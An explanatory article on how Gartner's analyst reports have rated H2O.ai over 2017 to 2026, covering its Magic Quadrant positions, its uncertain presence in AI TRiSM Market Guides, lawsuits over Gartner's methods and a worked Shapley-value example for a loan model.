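# H2O.ai in Gartner's AI TRiSM market guides and other analyst ratings

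## What H2O.ai sells and how analyst firms classify vendors

H2O.ai is an American software company that sells tools for building, explaining and running machine learning models, mostly to large organisations in banking, telecommunications, healthcare and government. Buyers of such software often start with reports from industry analyst firms, which divide software into named markets and review the vendors in each. The best known of these firms is Gartner, which had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025. The two Gartner markets that matter most for H2O.ai are data science and machine learning platforms, and AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM), Gartner's name for tools that keep AI systems reliable, fair, explainable, private and secure.

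Gartner sells most of these reports by subscription, so outsiders usually learn of a placement from the vendor that received it.

### From 0xdata to h2oGPTe

H2O.ai began as 0xdata and renamed itself in 2014 after its H2O software. Sri Satish Ambati and Cliff Click wrote the first version of H2O, released in 2011. The software spreads a dataset across the memory of several machines and trains standard statistical models on it, such as linear models, random forests, gradient boosting (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and neural networks. Data scientists usually run it from R or Python. H2O is free and open source, and the company earns its money from support and from the commercial products around it.

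Driverless AI is H2O.ai's main commercial product for prediction. It derives useful inputs from raw data, chooses an algorithm and tunes its settings, which a data scientist would otherwise do by hand. It also includes tools for explaining the finished model. The generative products came later. *H2O.ai Recognized as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Coss, 2026), an article on the company's own site, lists h2oGPTe for generative AI and agents, Super Agent for tasks with many steps, and Agents Builder for people who write little code. In the same article, the company describes its main distinction as the option to run all of this on a customer's own machines, even ones with no outside network connection.

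### Explaining a loan score

Explainability covers methods that show why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves overall. A common approach splits an output into the contributions of its inputs. For example, a hypothetical loan model estimates the chance of default from an applicant's debt and whether the applicant has missed a payment. It estimates 10% for an average applicant and 24% for one with high debt and a missed payment. This approach would divide the extra 14 points between the two inputs.

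Suppose the model gives 16% when it has only the debt figure and 14% when it has only the missed payment. Adding debt first raises the estimate by 6 points, and the missed payment then adds 8. In the other order, the missed payment adds 4 and debt adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives each input its share:

- debt: (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points
- missed payment: (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points

The shares add up to the score (10 + 8 + 6 = 24). These averages are called Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide a group's winnings among its members. Twenty inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so software has to approximate the values or use the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

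The split explains the model's score but doesn't directly measure the applicant's real prospects. Paying off the debt might lower the true risk by more or less than 8 points. Calculating a score from "only the debt figure" also requires an unstated choice about how to fill in the missing input. When inputs are correlated, different choices give different splits.

Even so, a bank can use the result to find faults in the data. If the missed payment appeared to lower the estimated risk, a reviewer would suspect such a fault, even if the model looked accurate on average. Catching these faults is part of model risk management, the practice of validating, documenting and monitoring models whose errors could cause losses.

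The Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators issued the current US guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from decisions that rest on a model's output. It divides validation into three parts: checking that the design is sound, comparing outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model in use. Explainability comes up once, under the first part. When reviewers cannot easily assess a model's theory, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A model made of hundreds of small decision trees is a fair example because it has no theory to assess. The regulators also expect banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

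Older sales material for explanation tools tends to cite SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and ignoring it will not in itself draw supervisory criticism, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act where poor model management leads to unsafe practices or broken laws, so large banks have reason to want explanations, but the guidance does not require them to buy explanation software.

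Generative and agentic AI fall outside the April guidance. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", its new term for AI in general, and said the framework applies more to generative systems and agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the framework as creating no new supervisory expectations for banks (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The April guidance therefore covers a credit model built with H2O.ai's Driverless AI but not a bank's h2oGPTe assistant.

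### Three Gartner formats

Gartner reports on vendors in three main formats, and a company's announcement can make them sound alike.

The Magic Quadrant, a square chart of one market, is the only one of the three that compares vendors with each other. The vertical axis, Ability to Execute, measures how well a vendor delivers its products and supports its customers. The horizontal axis, Completeness of Vision, measures its grasp of where the market is going, its strategy and its innovation. Leaders are high on both axes, Challengers only on execution, Visionaries only on vision, and Niche Players are low on both. H2O.ai was a Visionary in 2026. Gartner's *FAQ* on the method lists fifteen weighted criteria, seven for execution and eight for vision, which include pricing, marketing and geographic strategy as well as the product. A vendor's position on the chart therefore doesn't show buyers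 how good its explanation tools are. Gartner compares products by use in a companion report, Critical Capabilities.

A Market Guide usually covers a market that is too young for such a comparison. It defines the market and names some "representative vendors" as examples, without ranking them or claiming to name them all. A listing shows that Gartner's analysts thought the company's product fitted the definition, but not that it was better than competing products. A company's absence proves very little.

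The Hype Cycle, which Gartner introduced in 1995, rates technologies. Gartner places each one on a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and then rises slowly towards ordinary use. Most entries list a few sample vendors. If Gartner puts explainable AI near the peak and names H2O.ai as a sample vendor, the rating applies to explainable AI, not to H2O.ai.

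### How a vendor gets onto the chart

Gartner sets entry criteria for each Magic Quadrant, such as market presence, product features and customer interest. It says vendors cannot gain entry by paying or persuading its analysts, and cannot opt out. Gartner (2025) explained in a February post that its analysts include every vendor that meets the criteria, whether or not the vendor cooperates.

The Connecticut Supreme Court's January 2020 ruling in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* describes how Gartner produced one report on network monitoring. Gartner announced the report in July 2013. In September, it sent NetScout, a vendor in that market, a market definition, the criteria for entry and evaluation, a timetable and a survey, which NetScout returned on 1 October. In December, analysts circulated draft charts, which colleagues reviewed. In January 2014, Gartner showed NetScout its placement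 and the draft text about it, and asked for specific corrections. Gartner published the report on 6 March 2014.

Gartner has since changed how it gathers evidence from customers. It usually asked each vendor for five to seven customer references, according to IIAR's *Tis the season for Gartner methodologies* (2017), a note from an association for people who manage vendors' dealings with analysts. Vendors picked these customers, so the sample leaned towards satisfied ones. Gartner dropped the requirement in April 2021 and replaced it with a Customer Interest Indicator, according to Influencer Relations' *Locked Out of the Magic Quadrant?*, a guide for vendors by the consultant Duncan Chapple. This score combines how often Gartner's clients ask about a vendor or search for it on Gartner's site with outside signs such as online reviews and job advertisements. In several markets in 2023 and 2024,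 only the top 16 to 25 vendors on this score could appear in the Magic Quadrant.

Chapple's examples are cloud databases, observability software and data governance, so the guide does not show how much the score counts in H2O.ai's market, where the 2026 chart had 18 vendors. If it counts there, it probably favours companies whose customers subscribe to Gartner. A data scientist who downloads H2O for free and never speaks to an analyst would add little to H2O.ai's score. Vendors can also influence the score to some extent. Chapple advises them to encourage customers with Gartner subscriptions to tell analysts about their projects, and to get the product's name into job advertisements.

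### Paying clients and two lawsuits

Vendors that Gartner rates can also be its customers. They buy advice from its analysts and the right to distribute copies of its reports. In the NetScout case, Gartner made the 2014 report available to 40,000 subscribers, and a little over 4,000 opened it. Copies that vendors had paid for drew about 18,700 views online and another 2,000 on paper. A vendor has little reason to pay for a report that rates it badly, so many of a Magic Quadrant's readers get it from companies that are happy with the result. H2O.ai offers visitors a free copy of the 2026 edition.

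Gartner (2025) responded to the charge of bias in a June post from its ombudsman's office. Gartner said that being a client never affects whether or where a vendor appears. Under its rules, as Gartner describes them, analysts who give vendors paid advice may not discuss research in progress or coach them on improving a position. Gartner's reports also carry a disclaimer, which H2O.ai reproduces under its announcement, that they consist of opinions and should not be read as statements of fact.

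Two vendors have tested that position in court. Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009) reported that ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, sued Gartner for $132 million after being classed as a Niche Player. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint, allowed ZL to amend it, and dismissed it again in 2010. The Ninth Circuit rejected ZL's appeal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeal judges noted that only one of Gartner's fifteen criteria directly concerned the product, and they found "no indication" that Gartner had tested any products. Gartner based its views on conversations with customers and references that vendors supplied. The judges held that nobody could therefore prove a placement true or false, so it could not be defamatory.

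NetScout accused Gartner of selling good ratings. Its complaint called Gartner's business model "extortionate by its very nature", according to Hill's *NetScout sues Gartner over Magic Quadrant ratings*. Some of the evidence looked bad for Gartner. Analysts who sold advisory services to vendors also helped place those vendors on the Magic Quadrant, and Gartner judged these analysts partly on the revenue they brought in. A draft from 2 December 2013 showed NetScout as a Leader. NetScout turned down a paid advisory day on 3 December. By 4 December it was on the line between Leader and Challenger. On 5 December it was well inside the Challengers' square, after the lead analyst had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control".

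The Connecticut Supreme Court nonetheless upheld a 2017 judgment that Gartner had won without a trial. Almost every vendor's position had worsened during the same revisions, NetScout's place relative to the others had hardly moved, and none of the emails linked the changes to money. The two vendors that spent the most on Gartner's advice ranked level with NetScout or below it, and NetScout's expert had found a link between spending and rank only by leaving those two out.

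The judges found that NetScout had not produced enough evidence of bias to put before a jury, and they compared claims of objectivity to "puffery", advertising talk too vague to prove or disprove. Gartner (2020) overstated this result when it announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". The ruling counts against the idea that Gartner traded rank for fees in one report. It does not rule out that analysts better understand a vendor that pays for many hours with them.

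### Analysts as makers of markets

Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who study the sociology of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argue that analysts can influence a market without being biased, because they help to create the markets they describe. Their book *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* draws on conversations with the founder Gideon Gartner and his staff. Once a firm like Gartner has named a class of software, decided which products belong in it and chosen the criteria for judging them, vendors can build towards those criteria and buyers can choose from a list. The short format of analysts' research adds to their influence. Pollock and his colleague Gian Campagnolo have written that Gideon Gartner's rivals were selling long reports when he introduced a single-page format, which became an industry norm.

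Gartner's definitions give this argument some support. Its FAQ describes Visionaries as vendors that "align with the Gartner view" of how a market will evolve, so a vendor's position on the horizontal axis depends partly on agreeing with Gartner. Influencer Relations, which advises vendors, recommends building blogs and product pages around the terms analysts are currently using. In 2026 Gartner renamed H2O.ai's quadrant from "Data Science and Machine Learning Platforms" to "AI Platforms for Data Science and Machine Learning". Two weeks after that edition appeared, Coss wrote that the market was moving toward "Composite AI", a term Gartner had promoted for years, and that H2O.ai was "already there". The announcement doesn't show whether the company had built towards the label or merely adopted it. Vendors also brief analysts all year, and analysts surely pick up some of their vocabulary from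 them.

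## H2O.ai in Gartner's Magic Quadrants, 2017 to 2026

Gartner has published eight editions of its data science quadrant since 2017, and H2O.ai appears in all of them. It was a Leader once, in 2018, and a Visionary the other seven times.

The evidence for H2O.ai's placements is better for some years than for others. KDnuggets, a news site for data scientists, used Gartner's charts to compare each of the first four editions with the previous one, in *Gartner 2017 Magic Quadrant for Data Science Platforms* (2017), *Gainers and Losers in Gartner 2018 Magic Quadrant for Data Science* (2018), *Gainers, Losers, and Trends in Gartner 2019 Magic Quadrant for Data Science* (2019) and *Leaders, Changes, and Trends in Gartner 2020 Magic Quadrant for Data Science* (2020). The 2021 placement comes from the company's own release, *H2O.ai Named a Visionary in 2021 Gartner Magic Quadrant Reports* (2021).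 Copies of Gartner's text are online for the next two editions, both titled *Magic Quadrant for Data Science and Machine Learning Platforms* (Jaffri and Popa, 2024; Jaffri and Hassanlou, 2025). Both give each vendor a short entry with strengths and cautions. The 2026 placement also comes from H2O.ai, in the article by Coss.

| Edition | Gartner's name for the market | H2O.ai's position | Source |
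| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2017 | Data science platforms | Visionary | KDnuggets |
| February 2018 | Data science and machine learning platforms | Leader | KDnuggets |
| January 2019 | Same | Visionary | KDnuggets |
| February 2020 | Same | Visionary | KDnuggets |
| 1 March 2021 | Same | Visionary | H2O.ai's release, *H2O.ai Named a Visionary in 2021 Gartner Magic Quadrant Reports* |
| 17 June 2024 | Same | Visionary | Gartner's text, by Jaffri and Popa |
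| 28 May 2025 | Same | Visionary | Gartner's text, by Jaffri and Hassanlou |
| 22 June 2026 | AI platforms for data science and machine learning | Visionary | H2O.ai's article, by Coss |

Gartner called the quadrant's market "advanced analytics platforms" from 2014 to 2016. KDnuggets listed H2O.ai among five vendors new to the quadrant in 2017.

Gartner then published no data science quadrant in 2022 or 2023. DataRobot (2024), a competitor of H2O.ai, mentioned "the years since Gartner last released" one, and Jaffri and Popa called their edition "a new Magic Quadrant".

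### Leader in 2018, Visionary in 2019

When H2O.ai joined the chart, KDnuggets described it as an open-source platform that ran deep learning and other advanced methods fast. KDnuggets' *Gartner Data Science Platforms* (2017), a critique of the same edition, reported that Gartner also found it "hard to use". The critic blamed this on Gartner's interest in "citizen data scientists", business staff who build models without much coding. Most people ran H2O from R or Python, so a test of ease of use for non-programmers would count against it. Gartner rated SAS and IBM as Leaders, but the critic pointed to a survey by the publisher O'Reilly in which 5% of data scientists used any SAS software and none used IBM's analytics software.

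A year later Gartner made H2O.ai a Leader too. Gartner cited the company's "significant commercial expansion" and its stronger position as "a thought leader and an innovator", as quoted by KDnuggets. The trade magazine CRN reported in *Here's Who Made Gartner's 2018 Magic Quadrant For Data Science* (2018) that H2O.ai was clearly ahead of every other vendor on Completeness of Vision. It scored well for deep learning, automation and how it worked with other open-source tools. CRN also said that IBM, RapidMiner, TIBCO and Angoss, all on the same chart, had built H2O's technology into their own products.

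In January 2019 Gartner moved H2O.ai back to Visionary. The company's rating for Ability to Execute had fallen, largely because of "comparatively low scores from reference customers" on several capabilities (Gartner, quoted by KDnuggets). Vendors chose their own reference customers at the time, so H2O.ai probably expected these customers to be favourable. Gartner scored that year's 17 vendors on 15 capabilities (DataRobot, 2019), but the summaries don't identify the ones on which H2O.ai did badly.

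In its own post, *Key Takeaways from the Gartner Magic Quadrant For Data Science* (2019), H2O.ai left out the low scores and the fact that it had been a Leader a year earlier. It reported that customers wanted the free H2O software and the commercial Driverless AI to work together better. It also promised more work on data access, data preparation and the management of projects and finished models. Customers probably rated the algorithms highly but disliked having to assemble so much of the rest themselves.

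Four of the five 2018 Leaders, including H2O.ai, lost that position in at least one of the next two editions; SAS was the exception. Alteryx became a Challenger in 2019 and was a Leader again in 2020. KNIME and RapidMiner fell to Visionary in 2020, mainly because they were growing more slowly than other vendors, KDnuggets reported. H2O.ai stayed a Visionary that year and said it was placed furthest of all 16 vendors on Completeness of Vision. If so, only its rating for Ability to Execute kept it out of the Leaders quadrant.

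### The quadrant for Cloud AI Developer Services

Gartner also rated H2O.ai in its Magic Quadrant for Cloud AI Developer Services. This market consists of AI services that software developers can add to their applications without being data scientists. H2O.ai reported a Visionary placement there in February 2020 and February 2021.

It reported a third in *H2O.ai Recognized as a Visionary in the 2023 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (2023), where the founder, Sri Ambati, called the company the only Visionary on the chart. An independent summary, CRN's *Gartner: AWS, Google, Microsoft Lead Cloud AI Developer Market* (2023), also shows H2O.ai as the only Visionary in its vendor-by-vendor list, although its introduction calls Clarifai a visionary too. Of the 11 vendors, H2O.ai came fourth on vision and around the middle on execution. Gartner liked that it developed products jointly with customers. However,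 only a quarter of its customers were developers and its marketing was not doing enough to attract more, which was a serious weakness in a market defined around developers.

In May 2024, H2O.ai announced that Gartner had named it a Visionary "for the Second Consecutive Year" (*H2O.ai Recognized as a Visionary in the 2024 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, 2024). Gartner had also published a 2022 edition, in which Microsoft was a Leader (Microsoft, 2022). If H2O.ai's count is correct, it was not a Visionary in the 2022 edition.

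The 2024 placement in this quadrant is the last that H2O.ai is known to have announced. Its 2025 and 2026 announcements cover only the data science quadrant. Gartner may have ended the developer quadrant, or H2O.ai may have dropped out of it.

### Counting the consecutive years

H2O.ai described 2024 as its second consecutive year as a Visionary, 2025 as its third and 2026 as its fourth. These counts don't match the data science quadrant, and the second quadrant probably explains the discrepancy.

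In May 2024, H2O.ai's claim of a second consecutive year as a Visionary referred to the developer quadrant, where it had held that position in 2023 and 2024. In June the company covered both quadrants in one release, *H2O.ai Named a 2x Visionary by Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ Reports* (2024), and again claimed a second consecutive year. The claim is true if read loosely, since H2O.ai was a Visionary in at least one quadrant each year. But the small print cites a data science quadrant dated 22 May 2023, and that quadrant had no 2023 edition. The 2023 developer report has the same date, and all six authors cited had worked on the 2021 data science edition, so the citation looks like a copying error.

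H2O.ai's 2025 announcement left out the developer quadrant but continued the earlier count. It used "third consecutive year" for the data science quadrant alone, although it was only the second for that quadrant. Coss's "fourth consecutive time" continues the same count.

Other vendors have counted in ways that can be checked:

- Domino Data Lab (2026) called 2026 its third consecutive year as a Visionary. It starts after the gap, with 2024. On that basis H2O.ai's figure is also three.
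- Dataiku (2026) called 2026 its fifth consecutive time as a Leader. It first became one in 2020, so it counts editions and ignores the gap. On that basis H2O.ai's figure is six (2019, 2020, 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026).

H2O.ai was a Visionary in six consecutive editions. A count of four includes only the editions from 2021 on, and there is no reason to leave out the two before it. The full count is also more impressive, though it might lead readers to ask where Gartner placed H2O.ai before that.

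In the June 2024 release, H2O.ai also says it has appeared in both quadrants "in every consecutive year since the reports were introduced". This is wrong for the data science quadrant unless the company excludes the editions before 2017, which used another name for the market.

### What Gartner wrote in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 Gartner's praise had shifted towards generative AI. Jaffri and Popa listed H2O.ai's own open-source foundation model as a strength, along with its close work with customers and its large community of open-source users. Their cautions were similar to customers' requests in 2019. H2O.ai relied on partners for some data management, data preparation and governance features, and it split functions between so many products that people in different roles had trouble working together. Most of its customers were in banking, financial services and the public sector.

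A year later the cautions were mostly commercial. H2O.ai priced its cloud platform in "AI units", which customers found hard to understand and forecast. Prospective buyers didn't know the company well, and it had fewer consulting partners to help install its software than other vendors did. Jaffri and Hassanlou praised its tools for training small language models and its ability to connect predictive models to AI agents. They also counted 24 employees who were Grandmasters, the top rank on the data science competition site Kaggle. They no longer mentioned H2O.ai's reliance on partners for governance, but Gartner lists only three cautions per vendor, so this doesn't show that the company had fixed the problem.

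H2O.ai is a private company and need not publish its revenue, but the entry rules for 2025 give a rough idea of its size. A vendor needed an estimated $100 million in platform revenue in 2024, or $50 million with 20% growth, or $25 million with 40% growth. Gartner must therefore have estimated H2O.ai's platform revenue at $25 million or more.

Vendors also needed more than 55 points on Gartner's customer interest score. Gartner dropped Posit, which makes tools for R and Python users, for missing that threshold.

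### DataRobot and Domino Data Lab

DataRobot and Domino Data Lab are useful comparisons because, like H2O.ai, they are specialists competing with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DataRobot, like H2O.ai, became known for automated machine learning. Domino sells a platform that expert teams in regulated industries use to build and manage models.

DataRobot was missing from the 2018 chart. DataRobot (2018) said it chose not to take part because the report set complementary tools against each other. Gartner's current rules don't let a qualifying vendor opt out. In February 2019, after Gartner had named it a Visionary, DataRobot added a note saying it had reconsidered. It was a Visionary again in 2020 and first became a Leader in 2024. DataRobot (2026) reports that it has been a Leader in all three editions since.

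Domino joined the chart in the same year as H2O.ai, also as a Visionary. It fell to Niche Player in 2019, returned to Visionary in 2020 and has been one in each edition since 2024.

This is how Jaffri and Hassanlou summed up the three in 2025:

| | H2O.ai | DataRobot | Domino Data Lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Visionary | Leader | Visionary |
| Strengths | Generative AI tools; combining predictive models with agents; skilled staff | Plans for business applications built from agents; acquisitions; understanding of customers | AI governance; focus on particular industries; control of computing costs |
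| Cautions | Pricing hard to forecast; little known to buyers; few consulting partners | Seen as unsuited to experts; interface hard to navigate; plans depend on application vendors joining in | On few shortlists outside its main industries; less developed for business users; complex to install |

The cautions alone don't explain why DataRobot is a Leader and H2O.ai is not. Two of DataRobot's cautions are about the product or its reputation among expert users, and in 2024 Jaffri and Popa also criticised the company's high staff turnover and its prices, which were among the highest in the report. H2O.ai's low profile probably hurts its placement, since Gartner says a lack of recognition holds back Visionaries in this market. But Altair and IBM were Leaders in 2025 despite similar cautions about awareness. Gartner's text gives no scores for each criterion, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue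 growth or visibility separates the two companies.

A Leader position has also become less exclusive. Gartner named four of 17 vendors Leaders in 2019 and eight of 16 in 2025, but H2O.ai has stayed outside that group.

### The weight of explainability and governance

In 2025 Gartner gave a high weight to five of its fifteen criteria: product, overall viability, market understanding, product strategy and innovation. Viability covers growth and the range of a vendor's customers, so a company's finances weighed as heavily as its product. Gartner defined innovation partly by the quality of a vendor's generative AI features. Neither explainability nor governance is one of the fifteen criteria.

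Gartner's definition of the market listed tools for interpreting models as optional in 2024 (Jaffri and Popa) and as "common" but not mandatory in 2025 (Jaffri and Hassanlou). The analysts presumably considered these tools when they scored each product, but neither edition mentions explainability in H2O.ai's entry. H2O.ai itself had named its interpretability tools as one reason for its placement in 2019.

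Governance gets more attention in the vendor entries, but it doesn't seem to decide positions. Jaffri and Hassanlou judged Domino's governance tools ahead of competitors', but Domino was still a Visionary. SAS is an even clearer case, because it fell from Leader to Visionary in 2025, in the same edition in which Gartner praised its model risk management software. One of Gartner's cautions was that SAS's plans for AI agents and automation lagged behind its peers'.

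Buyers who care about governance can learn more from the companion report, Critical Capabilities. DataRobot says it had the highest governance score, 4.1 out of 5, in one of the 2024 reports. That supports its reputation for governance, though vendors rarely publicize their weaker scores.

### The 2026 edition

Gartner released the latest edition, which covers 18 vendors, on 22 June 2026. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Platforms for Data Science and Machine Learning* (2026), published a day later, also covers 18. Compared with the 2025 quadrant, the Critical Capabilities list adds Red Hat and Teradata, brings back Posit and drops Alteryx. It lists Altair as Siemens, which bought the company in 2025.

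H2O.ai was a Visionary again, as was Domino. Siemens (2026) was also a Visionary, though its Altair business had been a Leader a year earlier. H2O.ai attributes its placement to its investment in predictive, generative and agentic AI and to its support for customers who run AI on their own machines. This is the company's view of Gartner's reasons, and its announcement doesn't quote any strengths or cautions from the report.

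Gartner had chosen the new name for the market months earlier. In January, Jaffri (2026) wrote in *AI Platforms Accelerate Data Science and Machine Learning Market Velocity* that data science platforms were "now defined as AI platforms". Some vendors, including DataRobot, still cite the June report under its old title. Gartner had also widened the name in 2018, when it added "machine learning". Its analysts explained that people often thought the two fields "to be synonymous" (BigDATAwire, 2018).

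According to Coss, the market has expanded from traditional data science into generative AI, language models and agents. Most of that change came before the new name. In 2024 Gartner treated tools for working with generative models as optional. By 2025 it listed them as a common feature and said the market was increasingly focused on systems of agents.

The public abstract of the 2026 companion report lists 19 headings for the capabilities and uses that Gartner assessed, including generative model engineering, agent building, data science agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. "Governance, Risk, and Project Mgmt." is a single heading. Explainability has no heading of its own, although Gartner may assess it under another. Gartner has a separate 2026 quadrant for AI governance platforms.

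## H2O.ai and Gartner's reports on AI trust, risk and security

No public source shows whether Gartner named H2O.ai as a representative vendor in any edition of its Market Guide for AI TRiSM. Gartner has published three editions, in September 2021, January 2023 and February 2025, and outsiders know them mostly through the vendors it named. H2O.ai is not known to have announced a listing.

Gartner named H2O.ai as a sample vendor for responsible AI, but not for AI TRiSM, in its July 2023 Hype Cycle for AI. Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, published in June 2026, does not include H2O.ai.

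### Three editions of the Market Guide

According to *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (Jaffri, 2023), AI TRiSM covers tools for five purposes: explaining models, detecting anomalies in data and content, protecting data, managing models in use (ModelOps), and resisting adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. A bank with a loan model might use all five to explain each score, detect when new applications stop resembling the training data, protect applicants' records, track which version is live, and defend against people who have learned to manipulate the model.

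The first edition, dated 1 September 2021, had a separate category for explainability. Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, quotes Gartner's definition of explainable AI as capabilities that clarify to a particular audience how a model works, including its strengths, weaknesses, likely behaviour and possible biases. Gartner listed Fiddler under both explainability and data anomaly detection. Le announced in *Arize AI Listed In 2021 Gartner Market Guide* that Arize AI was also listed under explainability. Gartner listed HPE's Ezmeral ML Ops under ModelOps, and Diveplane (2021) also reported a listing.

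Gartner advised buyers to combine specialist tools because "most AI platforms will not provide all required functionality", a line that both Le and HPE quote. H2O.ai sells an AI platform, so Gartner was advising against relying solely on products like H2O.ai's. Gartner still listed platforms, including HPE's, which covers the whole process from preparing data to monitoring finished models.

In January 2023 Gartner combined explainability and model monitoring into one category. The other three were privacy, ModelOps and AI application security (Robust Intelligence, 2023). Gartner named 14 vendors in the combined category, according to *Giskard mentioned as a significant vendor in Gartner's Market Guide* (Combessie, 2023). They included Giskard, Seldon, Arthur, Robust Intelligence and Arize AI. TruEra (2023) says it was also in the guide. The category was loose, and Robust Intelligence welcomed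 its listing but said it took a "fundamentally different approach" from the other companies there.

Gartner's reasons for the merger aren't public, but the products already overlapped. Fiddler calculated Shapley values and attached explanations to its monitoring alerts, so users could trace a fault to its cause. If a bank started recording debt in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, for example, a monitor would flag the unusual figures, and the Shapley values would show how far they had moved each score. Jaffri warns that companies must keep testing explanations while a model runs, because an explanation that was right at approval may not stay right.

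By the third edition, of 18 February 2025, explainability was no longer in the name of any category. Gartner now divided AI TRiSM into four layers, as outlined in Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025):

- AI governance: keeping track of AI systems and setting policies for them
- runtime inspection and enforcement: checking what goes into and comes out of a system, and blocking whatever breaks the policies
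- information governance: controlling which data the AI can reach
- infrastructure: securing the machines and software underneath

According to Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, the first two layers are new to AI and are partly merging into a market of their own, while the other two apply older technology to AI. The representative vendors in this edition included Monitaur and two other governance companies, ModelOp (2025) and Credo AI (Singh and Sanders, 2025, *Credo AI Featured in 2025 Gartner Market Guide*). The security companies HiddenLayer and Lasso Security (2025) also announced listings, and AIShield gave its category as AI governance and runtime inspection and enforcement.

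The risks that companies worried about most help explain the new design. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that these were data breaches, weaknesses in third-party products, and inaccurate or harmful output, and that deliberate attacks were still fairly rare. These worries are typical for a company that rents a language model and can't retrain it. Showing how much debt and missed payments each contributed to a credit score does little to address them.

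Gartner also changed its definition of AI TRiSM. The 2023 text includes "model interpretability and explainability", but a later Gartner web page, *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models*, has "model and application transparency" instead. Transparency is a looser term, because a vendor could arguably satisfy it by disclosing what a system does and what data it uses, without explaining individual outputs.

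### The gap in the record

The vendors' announcements don't show whether Gartner listed H2O.ai. They identify five of the 14 companies in the 2023 category for explainability and model monitoring, and TruEra may be a sixth. At least eight companies in this category alone remain unidentified, and H2O.ai could be one of them. Driverless AI's explanation tools would have suited the category, but so would many products that Gartner didn't list.

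The lack of an announcement from H2O.ai is also weak evidence. The company publicizes its Magic Quadrant positions, but a mention in a Market Guide is less valuable and may not seem to merit a press release. Such mentions can be very common. Before the end of 2023, TruEra had counted 26 Gartner reports that named it that year. A Gartner subscriber could answer the question in minutes by checking the vendor lists in the three guides.

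### Responsible AI but not AI TRiSM

The software company Hyland hosts a full copy of the 2023 Hype Cycle, so these lists don't depend on a vendor's account. Gartner put both technologies near the peak of inflated expectations and estimated that each had reached 5% to 20% of its potential users.

| | AI TRiSM | Responsible AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner's definition | Ensures "AI model governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and data protection" | An "umbrella term" for making appropriate business and ethical choices when adopting AI |
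| Analysts | Avivah Litan, Jeremy D'Hoinne, Bart Willemsen | Svetlana Sicular |
| Expected benefit | High | Transformational |
| Sample vendors on both lists | Arthur, Fiddler | Arthur, Fiddler |
| Other sample vendors | AIShield, Arize AI, ModelOp, Modzy, MOSTLY AI, Protopia AI, SolasAI, TrojAI | Amazon, Google, H2O.ai, IBM, Microsoft, Responsible AI Institute, TAZI.AI, TruEra |

The type of company explains why H2O.ai is on only one list better than explainability does, since both definitions mention explainability. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and H2O.ai all sell broad platforms for building AI, and all five are on the responsible AI list. The AI TRiSM list consists of smaller companies with narrower products, such as MOSTLY AI for synthetic data and TrojAI for security. In the AI TRiSM entry, Gartner also advised buyers to manage "best-of-breed toolsets", much as it had in the 2021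 Market Guide. Its analysts probably saw AI TRiSM as a set of tools that a company adds to its platform, and responsible AI as a way of working that a platform can support.

The split may also be partly accidental, because different analysts wrote the two entries, each entry had room for only about ten examples, and nothing required the analysts to compare lists. Arthur and Fiddler appear on both lists, so the analysts didn't treat the two categories as mutually exclusive.

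H2O.ai's absence from the Hype Cycle's AI TRiSM list doesn't show whether it was in the Market Guide published six months earlier. Giskard, Seldon, Robust Intelligence and TruEra all say they were in that guide, and none of them is on the Hype Cycle's list. TruEra is the closest parallel to H2O.ai, because Gartner named it for responsible AI in the same Hype Cycle.

### The first quadrant for AI governance platforms

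Gartner soon treated AI governance as a separate market. It published a Market Guide for AI governance platforms on 4 November 2025, according to Monitaur's *2025 Gartner® Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms (AIGPs)* (2025), and a Magic Quadrant on 16 June 2026. Trustible (2026) reports that Gartner defines these platforms as tools that help organisations comply with their own policies and responsible AI practices, with regulations, and with risk management frameworks.

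OneTrust describes the chart in full, and IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* names the same 13 vendors:

- Leaders: IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo
- Challenger: Holistic AI
- Visionaries: Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp, Monitaur and OneTrust
- Niche Players: Cranium AI, Relyance AI, Saidot and SAP

H2O.ai's absence from the quadrant means more than its absence from a Market Guide would. Gartner says it includes every vendor that meets a quadrant's entry criteria, so it presumably decided that H2O.ai didn't. It may have judged that H2O.ai had no AI governance product, or that its product was too small or lacked a required feature. Gartner gave honourable mentions to some vendors outside the 13 in the quadrant, including Trustible, but H2O.ai is not known to be among them. Gartner's customer review site lists H2O.ai under two markets, neither of which is AI governance.

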